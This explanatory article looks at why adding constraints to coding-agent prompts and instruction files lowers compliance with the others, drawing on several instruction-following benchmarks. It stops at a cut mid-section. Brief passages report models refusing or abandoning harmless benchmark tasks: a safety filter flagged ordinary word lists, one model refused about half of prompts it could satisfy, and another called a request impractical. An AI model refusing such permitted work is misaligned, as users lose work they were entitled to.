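# Why adding instructions to a prompted coding agent can reduce its compliance with the others

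## What is the whack-a-mole pattern in prompted coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Developers steer these agents mostly through written instructions in ordinary language, such as how to format code, which tests to run and which files to leave alone. A constraint is a requirement narrow enough that someone can judge whether the agent followed it. Most developers call it a rule.

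Many developers report that when they add a constraint to a coding agent's prompt to stop one failure, that failure stops but a different one appears. They call this pattern whack-a-mole, after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up from a different hole.

### Where an agent's instructions come from

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published in January 2026, describes the agent's basic cycle. The agent takes the user's request and builds a prompt, the full text sent to the model. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for short pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens. Those tokens may form an answer or a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. If they form a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

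The prompt therefore grows with every step. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one step, and OpenAI counts both input and output towards that limit. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which can fill the window. The constraints share this space with source code, test logs and anything else the agent has read.

A coding agent receives several layers of instruction, including the user's request. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), OpenAI's server supplies a system message that defines Codex's core behaviour, and definitions of every available tool come after it. Developers who build their own agents write this text themselves and call it the system prompt. It can include coding standards, for example, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The next layer is instruction files, which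 are text files usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They are stored in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, and the agent reads them at the start of a session. Some agents also have skills, which are instructions for one kind of task that the agent loads only when they seem relevant.

Instruction files can come in layers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes separate files for the organisation, the user, the project and subfolders. Claude Code joins these files together, so a later file does not replace an earlier one. If a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude may follow either. A developer who has written twenty lines in a project file may therefore be running an agent that faces many more than twenty constraints, some of them written by other people.

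Nothing forces the agent to follow this text. Anthropic describes the contents of these files as context, not enforced configuration. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that maintains the AGENTS.md format, likewise says that an instruction to leave a file alone does not guarantee that the agent will. The foundation also notes that Codex by default cuts off the combined instruction files at 32 KiB. Constraints beyond that point fail because the model never receives them.

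### How the pattern unfolds

One developer's account of a network-diagnosis agent shows a simple form of the pattern. The agent works like a coding agent, though it wasn't built to write software. When a user says they can't get online, it investigates, applies a fix and checks the result. Early in the project, whenever the agent missed a cause, the developer added that cause to the system prompt. One line described the range of addresses that internet providers use when many customers share a single public address. Other lines covered a Wi-Fi login page and the placeholder addresses that some proxy software hands out.

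The prompt became longer and, in the developer's judgement, more brittle. The list could never be complete, because a connection can fail in endless ways. Some of the lines were unnecessary, because in transcripts the model recognised the placeholder addresses without help. The developer eventually stopped listing symptoms and gave the agent a general, read-only command line with a list of permitted commands, so that it could investigate problems nobody had foreseen.

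In the whack-a-mole pattern, someone sees a coding agent fail and adds a line to the prompt. They run the same case again and the failure is gone. Some time later another failure appears, they add another line, and the cycle repeats.

That next failure can be a new case that no instruction had covered, as it usually was for the network agent, or an old constraint that the agent used to follow and now breaks. Developers call both whack-a-mole, but only a broken old constraint gives any reason to suspect that the new instruction caused the failure.

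The phrase "whack-a-mole" has no single traceable origin. An early written use for prompts is in Husain's *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (March 2024), which describes Lucy, an assistant for estate agents. Quick prompt edits improved Lucy rapidly at first, but its performance levelled off as it took on more functions. Fixing one kind of failure brought out others, and the prompts grew long and unwieldy as the team tried to cover every edge case. Husain attributed much of the trouble to poor measurement, since the team had little more than general impressions of how well Lucy performed across its tasks.

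Engineers described this experience before it was called whack-a-mole. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin and colleagues (2023) interviewed engineers who were adding AI assistants to existing products. One said that writing prompts was "turning into a headache" because the prompts had to handle so many corner cases. Another had given the model a fixed format for its answers and found that this sometimes worked but "also introduces a bunch of other issues". A third concluded that doing too much with one prompt was a mistake.

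For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin, Rao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers about the last prompt-based program each had written. Eight had seen a prompt's performance get worse during development, often after they added new requirements. One said that earlier instructions would suddenly "deactivate". Another, building an agent that generates code for software testing, said that the model followed some guidelines and disregarded others, "especially when they're conflicting or overlapping in nature".

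These are recollections, and interviews cannot isolate the effect of adding a line to the prompt. Model output varies from run to run, so a failure that seems new may have happened occasionally before the line was added. The underlying model can also change. One developer told Liang and colleagues that a minor version change "broke almost everything".

Contradictory instructions are easy to document. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024) traced how prompts in public software projects changed over time and confirmed 15 cases in which a prompt had become inconsistent. Eight were plain contradictions. In one, the developers asked for chapters that were "a meaningful length and not short" and later in the same prompt wrote "Keep it short!", so no model could fully satisfy both instructions. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) reports the same problem in the rule files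 of the coding tools Cursor and Cline, where the text can grow very large and the rules start to conflict.

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, an October 2026 paper, describes how the developers of a physics-questioning agent tried a series of plausible fixes that failed. When they banned certain phrases, the banned behaviour became more common. An example added to clarify one point appeared in unrelated output, and some behaviours they had fixed came back. The developers found these failures by running the agent against simulated students, especially badly behaved ones, rather than by rereading the prompt.

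### Why instruction files keep growing

The number of people exposed to this loop has risen quickly. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories in November 2026, excluding copied and archived repositories. That is about 70 times the roughly 20,000 in August 2025, though the multiple is approximate because the earlier figure is a rounded one ("over 20k") from old copies of the format's website. About half of the files are in subfolders, and 719,000 separate repositories have one at the top level. There were another 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Of the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub, 52 had an instruction file of some kind.

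AI agents now write these files alongside people. In the edit history of those 52 projects, Sharma found that the share of edits openly credited to an AI agent rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026, excluding one project with an unusual number of such edits. The true share is probably higher, since many tools do not record their involvement.

The individual files grow as well. Chatlatanagulchai, Li, Kashiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of them and found that developers maintain them through frequent, small additions. Anthropic's documentation encourages this habit by advising users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something Claude should have known. It also advises them to keep the file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and to remove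 old or conflicting instructions periodically.

Most maintainers add instructions without clearing out old ones. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file held 39 at its last recorded version. Two thirds of instruction losses came in edits that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first mass rewrite, the typical file lost 73% of its instructions and then grew by 4.8% per edit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

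Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they wrote a line. Adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one safely requires some confidence that the old failure will not return, which is hard to test. Suppose two lines in a file both prevent the same mistake. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both brings the mistake back. A full check would have to try every combination of lines, about 550 billion for a file of 39 instructions. Someone who remembers the reason for a line can skip this testing, but fewer than 1% of the instructions had their reason written down.

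The data fit this account reasonably well. The chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction falls with its age, whereas it should rise if most deletions removed outdated instructions. This is a correlation, though, and the repository histories record only what people wrote, so they cannot confirm Chakrabarti's claim that prompts grow until the agents stop functioning.

Shortening an instruction file does not reliably help either. In a small test on real repositories, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, Chakrabarti compared files before and after their maintainers' mass rewrites. The average file shrank from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of relevant instructions that the agent satisfied fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. Some of the deleted lines were evidently useful. Chakrabarti suspects that files grow back because maintainers run into the old problems again and restore the lines.

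### Three ways to score the same run

Whether an agent "follows its instructions" depends a lot on how one counts. Suppose a developer asks for a password-reset page in a project with five constraints: indent with two spaces, run the tests before committing, keep request handlers in one folder, add no new libraries, and leave the database structure alone. The agent builds a working page and follows four of the constraints, but installs a new library.

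Per-constraint compliance is the share of constraints that the agent satisfies, here four out of five, or 80%. Joint compliance is the share of runs in which the agent satisfies every constraint, so this run counts as a failure. Task success measures only whether the code does its job, which it did in this run.

Suppose the developer discards the work and runs the agent again. This time the agent follows all five constraints, but the reset link is broken. Over the two runs, per-constraint compliance is 90%, joint compliance is 50% and task success is 50%. Neither run produced a working page that meets all five constraints. Published compliance figures of 90% and 50% can therefore describe the same behaviour.

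### Three claims inside one complaint

Developers who complain of whack-a-mole usually have three claims in mind, and each of them could be true without the others.

*Compliance falls as the number of constraints grows.* Joint compliance would fall even if each constraint stayed equally easy to follow, because a longer list gives the agent more chances to fail. A fall in per-constraint compliance is more worrying because it means the agent has become worse at following the average constraint.

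Adding a new instruction may make the agent break an earlier one that it would otherwise have followed. Testing this requires running the same tasks repeatedly with and without the new instruction. A developer who edits a prompt, reruns one case and later sees a different failure can't tell from that alone whether the edit caused it.

*Dividing the system helps.* The usual proposal is to split the work among modules (stages, sub-agents or sets of instructions loaded on demand) so that each receives only its own constraints. Shorter lists may well be easier to follow, but a module can also break a rule it wasn't given, so the proposal could fail even if the other two claims are right.

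## How many constraints can a model keep at once?

The simplest way to study the effect of a longer list of constraints is to test a model outside an agent, with no tools and no history of earlier steps. Researchers give the model one prompt with a list of constraints, check which ones its response satisfies, and repeat with a longer list. In these tests, compliance eventually falls as the list grows, but estimates of the limit range from fewer than ten constraints to several thousand.

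### Required words in a business report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. Their test, IFScale, treats each word as one constraint. The words came from the annual reports of American companies, and the lists ran from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five random lists at each length. A program searched each report and accepted only exact matches, so "accountable" did not count as "accountability". The researchers asked again if a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote something that a second model judged incoherent.

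When the list had 500 words, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of them. Compliance fell in three ways as the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues call threshold decay. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply within the first hundred words and then levelled off at a low score.

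| Model | Shape of decline | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high effort) | Threshold | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | Exponential | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
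| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

When models failed, they mostly left words out. Given a list of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one it included in the wrong form. Models that reason at length before answering generally did best but took much longer. o3 took 26 seconds for a list of 10 words and 220 seconds for a list of 250.

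When o3 had to include 250 listed words, it complied with 97.8% of the instructions, so its average report still lacked five or six of the words. Some of the difficulty also comes from fitting the words into a report. When the list grew to 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent.

These scores were out of date within a year. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun of IFScale in May 2026. Arize sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has released its code and data. It first repeated the test on three of the original models, and its scores came within 3 percentage points of the old ones on short lists and within about 10 points on lists of 500 words.

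Arize then tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These newer models all scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed. GPT 5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the four, began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

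Arize sums this up as a rise from 200–300 constraints to about 2,000, a nearly tenfold improvement in a year. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the model, and the turning points are rough estimates. The tests made 92 calls to GPT 5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs.

Some failures at these lengths were largely unrelated to losing track of a list. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT 5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the request was impractical. Arize cautions that a model's success with thousands of required words does not prove it would follow every kind of instruction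 in a long file.

### Where "150 to 200 instructions" comes from

Developers often repeat that a model can follow 150 to 200 instructions. One popular source is Kyle (2025), *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a guide on the website of the software company HumanLayer. Kyle gives this range for the best reasoning models, while acknowledging that nobody had studied the matter very rigorously. Kyle also estimates that Claude Code's system prompt contains about 50 instructions, which would take up nearly a third of that limit before the developer adds any.

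Arize's writer heard the same figure in a conference talk and traced it to IFScale, but that paper, by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, sets no such limit. The range is close to two of its results: the two best models stayed near-perfect through 150 words or more, and models favoured words early in the list most strongly at around 150 to 200. The figure is a poor summary even for the models of 2025, since o3 still scored 97.8% with 250 words, while GPT-4o scored only 49% with 100.

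Kyle's subtraction is also valid only if every instruction uses up an equal part of one budget. IFScale tested a single, fairly easy kind of constraint. Using the word "revenue" somewhere in a report has little in common with running the tests before every commit, and the data don't show how many instructions of the first kind equal one of the second. Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines concerns length, so it doesn't support the figure either.

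### Mixed constraints on prose and code

Real instruction files mix many kinds of constraint. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests that come closer to this mix and reports results for ten models from 2024 and early 2025. In both tests, the task stays the same while the number of constraints changes, and programs check compliance.

ManyIFEval consists of 216 writing tasks with one to ten constraints each, such as a minimum length, an exact number of bullet points, a forbidden word or a ban on commas. The researchers left out kinds of constraint that conflicted easily with others or that models rarely satisfied even alone, and they combined only compatible ones. GPT-4o satisfied 94% of constraints when given one at a time and 85% when given ten. Its joint compliance, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint, fell from 94% to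 21%. At ten constraints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% joint compliance. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 53% at its low reasoning setting and 78% at its high one, the best result.

StyleMBPP does the same for code. It has 500 short Python problems and up to six style rules: include a licence notice, indent with two spaces, describe each function, write certain comparisons in the approved way, keep lines to 79 characters, and give variables names of at least three letters. With all six rules, joint compliance was 68% for GPT-4o, 37% for o3-mini at high effort, 13% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programs still passed their tests about as often as before, so a developer who looked only at task success would have noticed little change.

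Much of the drop in compliance came from one rule, the 79-character limit on line length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 99% to 20%. Since every six-rule prompt includes the line-length rule, Claude could not have followed all six rules more than 2% of the time, however well it followed the other five. GPT-4o's per-constraint compliance did not drop; it was 93% with one rule and 94% with six.

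Testing every combination of constraints would be impractical, so Harada and colleagues looked for a way to predict joint compliance. Their simplest successful method is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data:

P(n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bn))

Here n is the number of constraints, P(n) is the predicted chance that a response satisfies all of them, and a and b are numbers fitted to the test results. When b is negative, P(n) falls as n grows. The formula does not account for which constraints are in the prompt. Even so, its average error on held-out combinations stayed within about 10 percentage points, and for ten writing constraints it was 2 points.

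The curve is less reliable beyond the list lengths used to fit it. Its predictions for ten writing constraints were off by 3 points on average when it was fitted to data on up to nine, but by 15 when it was fitted to data on up to five. In the code test, predictions for six rules from data on up to three were similarly unreliable. A team that has tried five constraints therefore can't safely use this curve to predict results for fifty.

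Another way to predict joint compliance is to multiply the success rates of the individual constraints. When the researchers measured each rate with no other constraint present, the product missed the true joint compliance at ten constraints by 34 points on average. When they measured each rate in prompts that also contained nine other constraints, the error fell to 2 points. How well a model follows a constraint on its own therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well it follows that constraint in a list.

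Harada and colleagues also compared their checking programs with the common shortcut of asking a language model whether a response satisfies its constraints. With GPT-4o as the judge, joint compliance appeared to be 82% at five constraints, when it was actually 57%, and 66% at ten, when it was actually 21%. Because the judge's error grew with the number of constraints, a study that relied on such a judge could miss much of the decline in compliance.

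Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested newer models with many more mixed constraints, from 10 rules to 160. Each prompt asked for a short essay and included five rules: a word-count range, a fixed number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Each percentage below is the share of 160 responses that broke no rule.

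| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model produced a fully compliant response. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, since rewording it is unlikely to help much after that.

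The format of the rules mattered less than their number. Eliav wrote the same rules as a Markdown list (a simple notation for headings and bullets), plain text, prose and a table, and no format was best for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash did especially badly with prose. At 40 rules, its per-constraint compliance was 18 points lower than with plain text, and some of its responses contained only a fragment of what looked like internal checking instead of an essay.

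The rules' position in the prompt also had inconsistent effects. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's per-constraint compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. A developer could reasonably try both positions, since advice based on one model may be wrong for another.

### A test made of identical rules

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) argues that all these tests share a problem. The number of constraints is supposed to measure how much the model has to handle, but a longer list also changes the task. In IFScale, every word has to fit into the same coherent report, so each addition makes the others harder to place. The constraints in ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP all act on one text or one program, and some are much harder than others. The data cannot show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with the line-length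 rule collapses because the model has reached a limit or because six rules are harder to satisfy together.

Another complication is that the mix of rules in Eliav's lists changes with their length. The five fixed rules, which are harder than the others, make up half of a ten-rule list but only 3% of a 160-rule list. Eliav therefore relies mainly on joint compliance, but Kutomanov points out that this measure is almost zero from 80 rules onwards, so it provides no information about the second half of the range.

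Kutomanov's alternative is a deliberately meaningless task. The prompt contains a stream of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and the model must copy out the text with every "lake" changed to "stone". The rules all have the same form, and following one never changes what another requires, because no replacement word appears in the original text or on the left-hand side of another rule. A program can compute the correct output in advance and mark each replacement right or wrong. One small example has 20 words of text and two rules. Each word to be replaced occurs five times, so a single response gives ten separate results.

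Kutomanov then defines a model's capacity as the number of rules it can handle while still making a chosen share of replacements correctly. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale 95% is about 2.9 and 50% is zero. A model starts with a reserve, which is the gap between its log-odds under the lightest load and the log-odds at the chosen pass mark, adjusted for the fact that some prompts are harder than others. Each rule after the first uses up part of the reserve. If a(r) is the amount used by rule r and Δ is the reserve, the capacity is essentially the largest m for which

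a(2) + a(3) + … + a(m) ≤ Δ

Kutomanov applied the method to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, with 2,958 prompts and 642,430 individual replacements. At a pass mark of 95%, the model's capacity was about 37 to 38 rules.

Accuracy declined gradually as the rule list grew. With other conditions equal, each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43, so one doubling would reduce a 95% success rate to about 92.5%. The output collapsed only when the list was very long. All nine prompts with 256 rules produced output that had entirely lost the structure of the text.

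Accuracy depended on the text as well as the number of rules. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text consisted of just the eight words to be replaced, but practically all of them right in a longer text of 64 different words. When every word in the text needed replacing, capacity at the 95% mark fell to about 18 or 19 rules.

The test shows, under unusually clean conditions, that GPT-4o mini gets worse at applying each rule as the list grows, even when the rules cannot interfere with one another. The test is precise but unrealistic, since no one asks a coding agent to swap random nouns, and the constraints in an instruction file vary and depend on one another.

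### Why published limits differ so much

The kind of constraint can matter more than the number. Kutomanov's test and IFScale both included GPT-4o mini, so their results can be compared on the same model. In Kutomanov's test, it could apply about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but in IFScale it included only 66% of 50 required words in a business report. Harada and colleagues' results with six constraints also vary by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint compliance was 68% on writing tasks and 1% on code, while GPT-4o's was 46% on writing tasks and 68% on code.

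Newer models also differ in which constraints they break. Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* compared GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 278 expert-written prompts, with three people scoring each response. GPT 5.2 scored about 11 points higher overall but broke formatting constraints more often (16.6% against 7.7%). For tables, the rates were 42.6% and 10.6%. Deccan AI concludes that the type of constraint predicts failure better than the model does.

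The limit can also change greatly with the measure and the pass mark. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 99% of the time, whatever else is in the prompt. If a developer wants at least 90% of responses to be fully compliant, the limit is 10 constraints. If the developer accepts full compliance in half of responses, the limit is 68. If the developer requires only that the model keep 95% of individual constraints, there is no limit. Arize's 99% for GPT 5.5 at 5,000 words is a high score, but it still means about 50 words were missing. Such a report would fail if judged by joint compliance, as in Eliav's study.

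Compliance varies widely between models and with a model's settings. With 100 required words in IFScale, scores ranged from 27% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Grok 3. Raising o3's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its score from 92% to 98% with 250 required words, and from 52% to 63% with 500.

Even a single model therefore probably has no fixed limit on the number of constraints it can keep. The threshold pattern in IFScale looks most like such a limit, but the size of o3's drop depended on the reasoning setting, and Kutomanov's figure for GPT-4o mini halved when a larger share of the words in the text had to be replaced. A team that wants a number for its own prompt has to choose a measure and a pass mark, then test its own constraints on its own model. This need not be a huge job if a program can check the constraints, since Harada and colleagues found that about 50 tasks at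 each list length were enough for a stable estimate of the curve.

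## Does a new constraint break the old ones, or only add another chance to fail?

Suppose a coding agent has followed a rule against installing new libraries for a week. The developer adds a line about error messages, and the next day the agent installs a library. Even if the model has not changed, there are four possible explanations, though the new line appears to have caused the failure.

The failure may be *chance variation*, meaning that the agent always broke the library rule about one time in twenty and this happened to be one of those times. A developer who ran the agent five times before the edit would then have had a 77% chance of never seeing the failure.

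*Accumulation* also leaves the library rule as reliable as it was. A long list gives the agent so many chances to fail that most runs break some rule, and this time it was the library rule. Under a *load effect*, the agent gets slightly worse at every constraint because the list is longer, whatever the new line is about. In a *conflict*, the new line interferes with the library rule in particular, perhaps by asking for coloured error messages, which are easiest to produce with a library.

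These explanations call for different responses. If the cause is a load effect, deleting any line should help a little. If it is a conflict, the developer has to change one of the two conflicting lines, and deleting others will not help. If it is chance, the edit did not make the agent worse at following the other instructions.

The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let pᵢ(n) be the chance that the agent keeps constraint i when the list has n constraints. If failures are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of keeping the whole list is

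J(n) = p₁(n) × p₂(n) × … × pₙ(n)

Accumulation lowers J, the probability of following every constraint, because each new constraint multiplies it by another number below 1. A load effect lowers the p values, the probabilities of following each individual constraint. When constraints A and B conflict, the multiplication rule fails for that pair because the agent follows both less often than P(A) × P(B).

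### One perfect fix among twenty constraints

New failures can keep appearing as constraints are added, even if the constraints don't interfere with each other. If an agent keeps each of 20 constraints in an instruction file 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it keeps all 20 in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs. The other 64% contain at least one failure.

The developer notices one of these failures and rewrites that line so well that the agent never breaks it again. The other 19 constraints are unchanged, so 62% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁹) still contain a failure. The chance that at least one of the next three runs fails is 95%, and any failure will involve a constraint other than the one the developer fixed.

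If the fix also has a small side effect, so that the agent keeps each of the other 19 constraints 94.5% of the time, the share of runs with a failure rises to 66%, which is worse than before the fix. The break-even point is about 94.7%, so a loss of just over a quarter of a percentage point on each of the other constraints cancels the benefit of fixing one constraint perfectly.

The developer can't recognise a load effect from the share of failed runs alone. If the original file had gained a 21st constraint that the agent also keeps 95% of the time, 66% of runs would contain a failure even if the agent kept the old constraints as often as before. The developer therefore has to score each old constraint separately. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 95% to 94.5% requires about 1,600 runs of each version, with all 19 constraints checked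 every time.

### Individual rates fall too

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested whether constraints interfere with one another or each only add another chance to fail. The study gave 15 models a topic to write about and one to twelve constraints. These came from 36 types, including an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word, a table of a given size and sentences in alphabetical order. Programs performed all of the nearly 370,000 checks, and a filter removed combinations that were provably impossible to satisfy.

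Averaged over the models, per-constraint compliance with k constraints closely followed this curve:

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint therefore reduced the average rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

Joint compliance fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints but the whole list only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, first dropped below 50% joint compliance at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

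The averages hide large differences in per-constraint compliance:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% |
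| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

Some of these declines have little to do with losing track of constraints. GPT-5.2 refused to answer about half of the prompts that it failed but could have satisfied. DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance fell much more slowly when it had a higher output limit, so part of its original decline came from reaching that limit.

Vasileva then used the phi coefficient to check whether constraints tend to fail together. The coefficient is 1 when two constraints always pass or fail together, 0 when their results are unrelated, and negative when one tends to pass as the other fails. The average over 601 pairs was only 0.067. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, it was 0.017.

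The few strong correlations were easy to explain. For example, phi was 0.50 between a constraint that fixed the number of sentences and one that required their first letters to spell a word, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. But failures are not always independent. In the earlier version's image task, where models had to select objects in a scene, phi averaged 0.89, as a model that misread the picture tended to fail every constraint.

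Vasileva concludes from the weak correlations in text that joint compliance collapses because constraints accumulate, not because pairs of them interfere. Accumulation certainly contributes, but it cannot explain why the compliance rate for each constraint falls. Weak correlations are compatible with that fall, because failures can be independent at every list length and still become more common as the list grows.

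Most of GPT-5.5's predicted loss in joint compliance at eight constraints comes from its falling compliance with each individual constraint. If it had kept its single-constraint rate of 98.4%, multiplication would give 88% joint compliance. With the 80.2% individual rate it actually achieved, multiplication gives 17%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since GPT-5.5's joint compliance was still above 50% at six constraints, where the same calculation gives 40%.

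The same calculation doesn't work for the average of all 15 models. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. Most of the successes come from strong models on easy prompts.

The code test by Harada and colleagues supports the same conclusion, as did their writing test. When they multiplied the compliance rates for six style rules, each tested alone, the result differed from the actual joint compliance by 31 points on average. When they used each rule's rate measured alongside the other five, the error was only 1 point. Adding the other rules therefore lowered compliance with individual rules, and multiplying these lower rates accounts for almost all of the remaining drop in joint compliance.

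### Which constraints decline fastest

In Vasileva's test, compliance with constraints on structure and order fell from its original level about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words and letters. Models produced the required paragraph structure almost every time when it was the only constraint, but 40% of the time on average across all list lengths. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time on average across all list lengths.

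Vasileva's explanation is that some constraints require continuous tracking while others need only a single decision. A model can satisfy a required-word constraint by including the word once, but a word count depends on every sentence. To test this, Vasileva compared how often responses fully satisfied each constraint with how close they came. For example, a 48-word text fails a 50-word requirement but earns a partial score of 96%. Compliance with constraints that had many such near misses tended to decline faster as the list grew (a correlation of −0.58).

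This could plausibly explain why Harada and colleagues found that compliance with the 79-character limit collapsed while compliance with other style rules held up. The limit applies to every line of a program, so one long line breaks it. However, the correlation across 36 types of constraint does not prove this explanation, and a constraint that requires continuous tracking also gives a model more opportunities to fail.

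Longer lists did not contain harder types of constraint on average, so the choice of constraints does not explain the decline. But fitting twelve constraints into one short text may be harder than fitting four, which was Kutomanov's objection to tests of this kind. Kutomanov's word-replacement test, in which no rule could affect another, is therefore still the cleanest evidence for a load effect.

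### How a choice of format can defeat other instructions

Some instructions interfere with one another. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on random combinations of up to 20 instructions, drawn from a set of 22 that a program could check. The prompts were mainly requests for advice. Each model followed about 96% of the instructions when given them one at a time. With 20 at once, Claude followed 60%, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

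One response from GPT-5-mini shows how a single choice can cause several failures. The prompt had eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a strict data format. The model produced valid JSON, stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and used the word "therefore". It broke the other four instructions, which required a separate line beginning "Summary:", a title of at most ten words, a section headed "Assumptions", and text entirely in lower case.

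Anand and Chattaraj describe all four as impossible once the model had chosen JSON, but their own list of impossible pairs includes only two of them. A JSON response can't have a separate summary line or a section heading outside the data. It can be entirely in lower case, and its first line can be short enough to count as a title. (The lower-case rule did have an impossible partner in the same prompt, since "Summary:" starts with a capital letter.)

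To map such clashes, they tested all 231 possible pairs of constraints and compared each pair's compliance rate with the product of the two individual rates. They classed 15 pairs as logically impossible, including nine that involved JSON and one that combined a 50-word maximum with a 150-word minimum. No model can satisfy both constraints in such a pair, so the failure is the prompt writer's fault.

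The more interesting conflicts are those that a model could have avoided. These are five of the strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

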